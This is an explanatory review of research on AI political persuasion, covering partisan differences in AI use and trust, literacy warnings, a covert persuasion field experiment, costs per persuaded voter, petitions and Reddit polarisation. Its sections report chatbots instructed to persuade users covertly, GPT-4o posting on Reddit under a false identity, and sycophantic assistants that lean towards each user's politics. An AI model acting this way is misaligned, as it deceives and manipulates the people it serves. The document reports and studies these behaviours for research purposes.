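Republicans and Democrats seem to differ less in their use of AI outside work. Gottfried and colleagues found almost no difference in whether people ever use chatbots, and a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,110 adult citizens found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI. The table compares the parties on several measures.

| | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
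|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at least a few times a week | 25% | 30% | Bloom and Makridis |
| Ever use chatbots | 49% | 50% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 17% | 15% | caucusai |
| Not comfortable with a chatbot helping them choose a candidate | 59% | 63% | Verasight |
| Not confident that US companies will develop AI responsibly | 53% | 65% | Gottfried and colleagues |
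| Have heard a lot about chatbots | 39% | 49% | Gottfried and colleagues |

The poll on using chatbots to learn about candidates grouped people by the party they planned to vote for in the congressional elections. Its 2-point difference is well within sampling error. Among independents, 68% said they were very unlikely to use a chatbot for this, compared with 60% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. This and the low figure for undecided voters in the same poll suggest that chatbots' political advice will mostly reach people who already support a party.

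Democrats and Republicans differ more in trust than in use of AI, and the difference in trust is recent. In 2024, they had similar confidence in AI companies. Since then, the share of Republicans who lack confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively has fallen from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats has risen from 54% to 74%. The change of president in 2025 is a likely reason. Axios reports that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year. Yet *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites an older finding that liberals were more positive about AI than conservatives, so which party is warier of AI may change within a few years.

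These questions are mostly about institutions. A Democrat who distrusts OpenAI's management may still believe ChatGPT's summary of a tax bill. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked about the chatbot itself, and found that among people who had read no warning about bias, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. That suspicion could protect Republicans from a left-wing slant, but it would do little against an assistant that leans towards each user's own politics, because a Republican who expects left-wing answers could easily mistake a right-leaning one for a fair one.

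### What each party's supporters know about AI

Evidence on how much Democrats and Republicans know about AI comes mostly from their own reports, which conflict. Democrats are more likely to have heard a lot about chatbots, but in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 47% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats said they knew more about AI than the general population. That experiment was small and recruited people online, so the percentages may not hold for each party as a whole.

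The same experiment also measured whether people who had used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, which is close to a test of knowledge. In each party, 54% did, so although Republicans rated their own knowledge higher, they didn't detect the bias more often. However, this comparison included fewer than 100 people from each party, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 10 percentage points.

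Someone can recognise a chatbot with a fixed slant without knowing that an assistant may adapt to its user. No survey appears to have tested whether awareness of this differs by party. A pollster could ask respondents whether ChatGPT would give the same answer about tariffs to someone who had told it they voted for the other party.

There is even less evidence from outside the United States. Bloom and Makridis leave other countries to future research, and there seems to be no comparable study of AI use or knowledge by party elsewhere. Lin and colleagues' election experiments did compare how easily each side's voters were persuaded. In Canada, talking to an AI that supported Mark Carney raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 5 points, with no clear difference between his supporters and Pierre Poilievre's. The AI that supported Poilievre also had similar effects on both camps.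 These estimates are imprecise, and equally persuadable groups could still differ in how often they use AI or how well they understand it.

### Whether knowledge protects people

A short warning can make people much harder for AI to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In one, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, they discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's view, or for a randomly chosen side if their view was near the middle.

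Some participants first read a warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The warnings reduced opinion change by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Adding to the warning which side the AI would argue made no detectable difference, and the warnings did not clearly reduce trust in generative AI.

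This seems to conflict with the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, in which a general notice about bias had no detectable effect. The difference in wording may explain why. Their general notice gave the fairly reassuring message that AI companies try to correct bias, whereas the warning in the newer experiments said that someone might have told the AI to manipulate people. People may also have had less reason to discount ChatGPT's arguments in the earlier experiment, because it was correcting economic misconceptions, while most of the newer questions have reasonable arguments on both sides.

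Teaching people how AI works may help too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 274 participants a tutorial on how language models are trained. These participants played the model, predicting the next word, imitating example answers and picking the response that would earn the higher reward. Others watched a video about the history of AI. An AI then tried to persuade each person to donate to charity, hand over money for no particular reason or book a featured hotel.

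The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. For someone with a 50% chance of being persuaded, that would lower the chance to about 37%. The result was barely statistically significant, and none of the tasks was political. Participants also rated their own AI literacy higher after the tutorial, but this did not explain why they were harder to persuade. Surveys of self-rated knowledge may therefore be a poor guide to which party's supporters are better protected against persuasion.

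Evidence on the effects of prior knowledge is weaker because researchers can't assign that knowledge at random. Fisher and colleagues found some sign that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were less affected by biased chatbots, but only for certain topics and budget items. Fan and colleagues found that neither education nor self-rated AI expertise clearly predicted who would be persuaded. Political knowledge doesn't seem to matter much either, at least in these experiments. Fisher and colleagues got the same results when they looked only at people who knew nothing about the topic beforehand. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, self-reported knowledge of the topic made no clear difference to how well the warnings worked.

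Only some of these studies compared the parties. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no clear difference between the parties in the effect of a partisan warning. Orchinik and Rand tested a neutral warning but don't report results by party, so it isn't known whether a neutral warning works equally well for both.

Protecting people from persuasion doesn't necessarily reduce polarisation. If an AI would have narrowed the gap between two groups from 40 points to 32, a warning that halves the AI's effect leaves the gap at 36. A warning might do more to reduce polarisation if it protected people from assistants that agree with them. But the AI in both warning experiments mostly argued against what people believed, so neither experiment shows whether a warning would do this.

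### When one group is less aware than the other

In a simple hypothetical example, one party has more users who don't realise that an assistant is accommodating them, like the unaware users in Egorov and Sonin's model. The two parties are equal in size and average 30 and 70 in their support for a policy. Everyone uses an assistant that tilts its answers 5 points towards the user's own side. Unaware users move the full 5 points, and aware users don't move.

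If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second are unaware, the averages become

30 − 0.6 × 5 = 27 and 70 + 0.3 × 5 = 71.5

The gap grows from 40 to 44.5. The less aware group becomes more extreme, and because more of its members move, the public's overall average also shifts towards that group's side, from 50 to 49.25.

With this kind of assistant, the gap widens with the total amount of unawareness, while the overall average shifts because one group is more unaware than the other. If 45% of each group were unaware, the gap would still grow to 44.5, but the average would stay at 50.

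An assistant with a different slant would produce a different result, even with the same 60% and 30% unaware:

| What the assistant does | First group | Second group | Gap | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives answers with no slant | 30 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Tilts 5 points towards each user's side | 27 | 71.5 | 44.5 | 49.25 |
| Tilts 5 points towards the middle | 33 | 68.5 | 35.5 | 50.75 |
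| Tilts 5 points in favour of the policy for everyone | 33 | 71.5 | 38.5 | 52.25 |
| Tilts 5 points against the policy for everyone | 27 | 68.5 | 41.5 | 47.75 |

Unequal AI literacy can change both the gap between partisan groups and the overall balance of opinion. Whether the gap widens or narrows, and which way the balance shifts, depends on what the assistant does. If it pushes everyone in the same direction, the gap changes only because the groups differ in literacy.

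Aware users probably wouldn't resist completely. If they moved half as far as unaware users, roughly the effect of the warnings Orchinik and Rand tested, an assistant that tilted towards each user's side would leave the groups at 26 and 73.25. The gap would be larger, at 47.25, but the overall average would fall by less than half a point, because awareness would make less difference to how far people moved.

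A party could also create unequal awareness deliberately, since a warning takes only a few sentences. Suppose an assistant pushes everyone 5 points against the policy, but only people unaware of the tilt are moved by it. If 60% of each group is unaware, support falls from 30 to 27 in the first group and from 70 to 67 in the second, leaving them 40 points apart. If the second group's party warns its own supporters and halves their unaware share to 30%, their support falls only to 68.5. The warning limits the party's losses but widens the gap to 41.5 points.

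## How much AI persuasion reaches voters outside experiments

A warning about persuasive AI makes no difference to voters who never encounter the persuasion. In most of the experiments so far, researchers paid people to talk to an AI about politics, so nearly everyone heard its arguments. In an election, the effect on the average voter also depends on how many people the AI reaches, how many of them pay attention, how much of the effect lasts until the vote, and how much people pass on to others:

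average shift = share reached × share who engage × effect of one conversation × share that lasts × (1 + spread)

Spread here means the extra movement among friends and family for each point of movement in the people who talked to the AI.

Suppose a campaign's AI texts 20% of voters and 2% of the recipients reply. The conversation moves each person who replies by 10 points, and a third of that shift lasts. If they don't influence anyone else, the average lasting shift across all voters is about 0.013 points. Making the AI twice as persuasive would raise this to 0.027, but getting half the recipients to reply would raise it to 0.33.

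In a December 2025 essay, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics makes a similar argument about digital media in general. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

There seems to be little evidence on whether people whose views shift after talking to an AI pass that shift on to others. Since friends often support the same party, any spread would probably stay mostly within the party where the shift began.

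### Eight weeks of arguments in passing

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla ran the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

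| Group | People | Chatbot during the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view when the topic came up | Unrelated topic |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Unmodified | Argued against the user's view |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Unrelated topic |

The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and everyday questions about work and money give a chatbot chances to mention it. The hidden instructions limited the chatbot to a sentence or two of argument, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally.

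Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions 0.034 standard deviations towards the side it argued, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. If the question about a universal basic income of $1,500 a month had been a ballot measure, open persuasion would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points and covert persuasion by 1. That 1-point change could easily be due to chance, and the 0.034 effect is only just statistically significant. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew over time.

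### Why covert persuasion did so little

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned universal basic income to only a third of the covert group, so the researchers added an economic news story and conversation suggestions to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw a mention of it.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference, though. Among people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings to discuss UBI heard more arguments for or against it, but their opinions didn't change any more than other people's.

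The effect may also fade over time, which could explain some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas someone in the covert group might have last read about UBI weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimate for those who heard the argument was 0.14. If the estimates are taken at face value, limited exposure, fading and a weaker message each reduced the effect by a factor of 2 to 3, which together gives the tenfold difference. This breakdown is rough, because people who had recently discussed money or work may differ from everyone else.

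The covert message was certainly weaker, since the sentences naming UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. An earlier test on the same platform supports this explanation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that covertly portrayed it positively. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore have a lasting effect when the conversation is about the subject itself.

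People also noticed the covert persuasion. Compared with the control group, they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less during the study, but that may be because they were paid to hold ten conversations a week.

### Agreement and other untested influences

The chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so any effect brought supporters and opponents of UBI closer together. Opponents moved by an estimated 0.057 standard deviations and supporters by 0.022, which would narrow the gap between them by about 0.08. The experiment didn't test an assistant that spent eight weeks supplying arguments for what its user already believed. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people preferred a chatbot that agreed with them and considered it unbiased, so a company might gain users by entrenching their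 opinions.

The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if an assistant had a general political slant. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from September 2026 in which 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss such a subject about once every twelve days. This is less than twice as often as the experimental chatbot mentioned UBI, but these users would presumably read more than a passing sentence each time. However, a slant on many subjects would be easier for auditors to find.

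Elections came up much less often, in about 0.5% of conversations with Claude and 0.7% of those in the experiment. Requests for a voting recommendation made up 0.01% of conversations with Claude.

The sample was 52% Democratic and 16% Republican, so the results may not reflect how each party's supporters would respond. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade, which might have a larger effect. They cancelled a follow-up survey because the covert effect was so small, so how long either effect lasted is unknown.

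### The cost of a persuaded voter

A campaign that doesn't own a popular assistant has to pay for attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, combined this cost with Zaller's idea that voters must receive a message before they can accept it:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / chance that reaching them changes their position

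In the first survey experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college fees by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. A second experiment, covering three policies, found no consistent advantage for a chatbot over short campaign adverts. The researchers then ran small advertising campaigns on Meta's platforms to find out how much it would cost to get people to talk to a chatbot.

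| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot's advantage depends almost entirely on the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that adverts are only 1% as effective in real life as in their experiment, but that chatbots are equally effective in both. That 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed. The median estimate was 14%, which would cut the cost of persuading a voter with adverts to about $7 and make the chatbot seven to ten times as expensive.

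They also concluded that chatbot persuasion would be hard to expand. The survey site has about 110,000 active American users, enough for 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advert offering $1, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Showing the advert to half of American adults would produce an estimated 57,000 votes, compared with 21,000 from a month of YouTube adverts. But the YouTube estimate is also based on the 1% assumption, and at 14% it would be 294,000.

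Later evidence suggests that AI has become better at persuading the people it reaches. The open conversation in the UBI experiment had an immediate effect of 21 points, compared with 13 in the college-fees experiment, although some of the difference may come from the choice of issue. If the same share of the effect lasted, the cheapest method would cost about $30 per vote instead of $48.

Reaching voters doesn't seem to have become much easier. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to its AI text messages. Vector Political had a similar rate, about one conversation per 100 messages. If those 100 messages cost $3 and a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, each vote gained costs $60, which is within the range Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025.

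A company that already runs a popular assistant doesn't have to pay to reach voters. If covert persuasion changed 1% of users' votes, an assistant with ten million users would change 100,000 votes at almost no cost. The field experiment doesn't establish an effect that large, and 1% may be too high for a divisive issue or for people who aren't paid to use the chatbot.

### Whether the influence is missing

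Simon (2026), who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He thinks AI persuasion will be limited for the foreseeable future because it is hard to get people's attention and then to shift a view they already hold.

Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI persuasion hasn't worked in the real world. He points out that Republicans paid for most of the AI-made adverts in the 2026 midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

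The foreign operations are good evidence that being able to produce text easily doesn't create an audience. The election result is much weaker evidence. Most of the spending was on adverts, whereas the strongest experimental results come from conversations. Republicans might also have done worse without the adverts, and polls can be wrong by four points for many other reasons. If 5% of voters had a conversation with a lasting effect of 5 points, the result would change by a quarter of a point, too little to detect within a four-point polling error.

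In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) defines persuasion broadly, to include attracting attention and building relationships. By that definition, he places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. He gives more weight to his general impression of AI's effects in the world than to the experiments, which he considers contrived, though he is moderately uncertain.

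One of his examples suggests instead that AI can be more persuasive outside a laboratory test than in one. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. It did better than about 98% of the forum's users, compared with about 78% in OpenAI's own test, in which contractors rated its written arguments. The Zurich posts freely misrepresented who was writing them, which most laboratory studies don't allow. But users of this forum had asked for counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to get their attention first.

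### Slow effects and political action

The strongest reply to Simon and Tadepalli is that a real effect on polarisation could go undetected for years. Suppose a pollster asks 500 supporters of each party about a policy every year, and answers within each party have a standard deviation of 25 points. The measured change in the gap between the parties between any two years would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points. If AI widened the gap by 1 point a year, the increase would take more than four years to show up clearly, and by then many other things would have changed too.

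Reports of misuse don't show how much AI persuasion reaches voters either. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment and malicious actors using it to produce content for influence operations, but acknowledges that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is.

Looking only at opinions could also miss effects on what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments. An AI spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and pig welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a conversation about something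 unrelated, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions most but had the smallest effect on whether people signed the petition (16.2 points). Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, the one that let the AI combine the other seven had the largest effect on signing (23.7 points). Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who did.

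AI persuasion could increase polarisation by making more partisans politically active. Suppose each party has 100 supporters, 10 of whom are active, and each party's AI persuades 20 more to act without changing their opinions. Politicians would then hear from 30 committed people on each side instead of 10, but polls of policy opinions would show no change. The petition experiments don't test this directly, since few if any of the causes were conservative, and signing a petition takes much less effort than campaigning.

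Like the opinion experiments, they relied on paying people for their attention. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found less impressive results on a real petition website, comparing petitions from before and after the site added an AI writing tool. The share that detection software labelled as AI-written rose from 9.4% to 53.3%, and human raters found the later petitions better written and more persuasive, but they were no more successful. Good writing predicted success before the tool arrived, but predicted it less well or not at all afterwards. Perhaps polished writing stopped being a sign of a committed organiser once anybody could produce it.

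### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

A study of Reddit appears to have found the kind of large effect on public debate that Tadepalli says is missing. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments on the site's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, on average by enough to move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. The comments also became less hostile, by enough to move a typical comment to around the 20th percentile for toxicity.

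The researchers couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from features of the text, such as its length and how predictable the wording was. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the political position of the post they replied to. This made exchanges within a party more one-sided and softened disagreement between parties, but the first effect was larger. Ideological polarisation increased mostly among people who commented less often, whose writing also showed the strongest signs of AI use.

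This pattern fits the theory that sycophantic AI entrenches opinions, but the change is hard to attribute to AI. ChatGPT became available to most of the forum's users at once, so there is no obvious comparison group. It also launched three weeks after the 2022 midterm elections, when political arguments might have cooled anyway. Wang and colleagues ran several tests which suggest that neither the elections nor wider trends on Reddit explain the results. Those tests make the AI explanation more plausible but can't rule out a change specific to this forum, such as stricter moderation.

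The size of the change is also a reason for caution. If users' positions on each side follow a bell curve, moving from the middle to the top 30% is a shift of about half a standard deviation. If a tenth of users wrote with ChatGPT and nobody else changed, those users would have had to move about five standard deviations. Either AI use was much more common than that, its influence spread to people who didn't use it, or something else changed as well.

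The measure of political slant may be part of the answer. It compares the words in each comment with the language that Democrats and Republicans use in Congress. Someone who once wrote that "the rich should pay their damn taxes" might, with ChatGPT's help, write that "wealthy individuals should pay their fair share". The second version is politer and sounds more like a Democratic politician, so the study could record more ideological polarisation and less hostility even if the writer's opinion had not changed. Similar rewording by conservatives would make their comments sound more Republican. Even if opinions became more extreme, lower toxicity shows only that people wrote more politely, and they may have disliked the other party as much as before.

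Hostility also fell in comments that appeared to be written without AI. Wang and colleagues interpret this as politeness spreading from AI-assisted comments to the rest of the forum, but something other than AI could also have calmed everyone down. ChatGPT's outages offer a way to distinguish these explanations. If using ChatGPT directly caused the changes, comments should become ruder and less partisan while it is unavailable, particularly among the infrequent commenters who seem to rely on it most.
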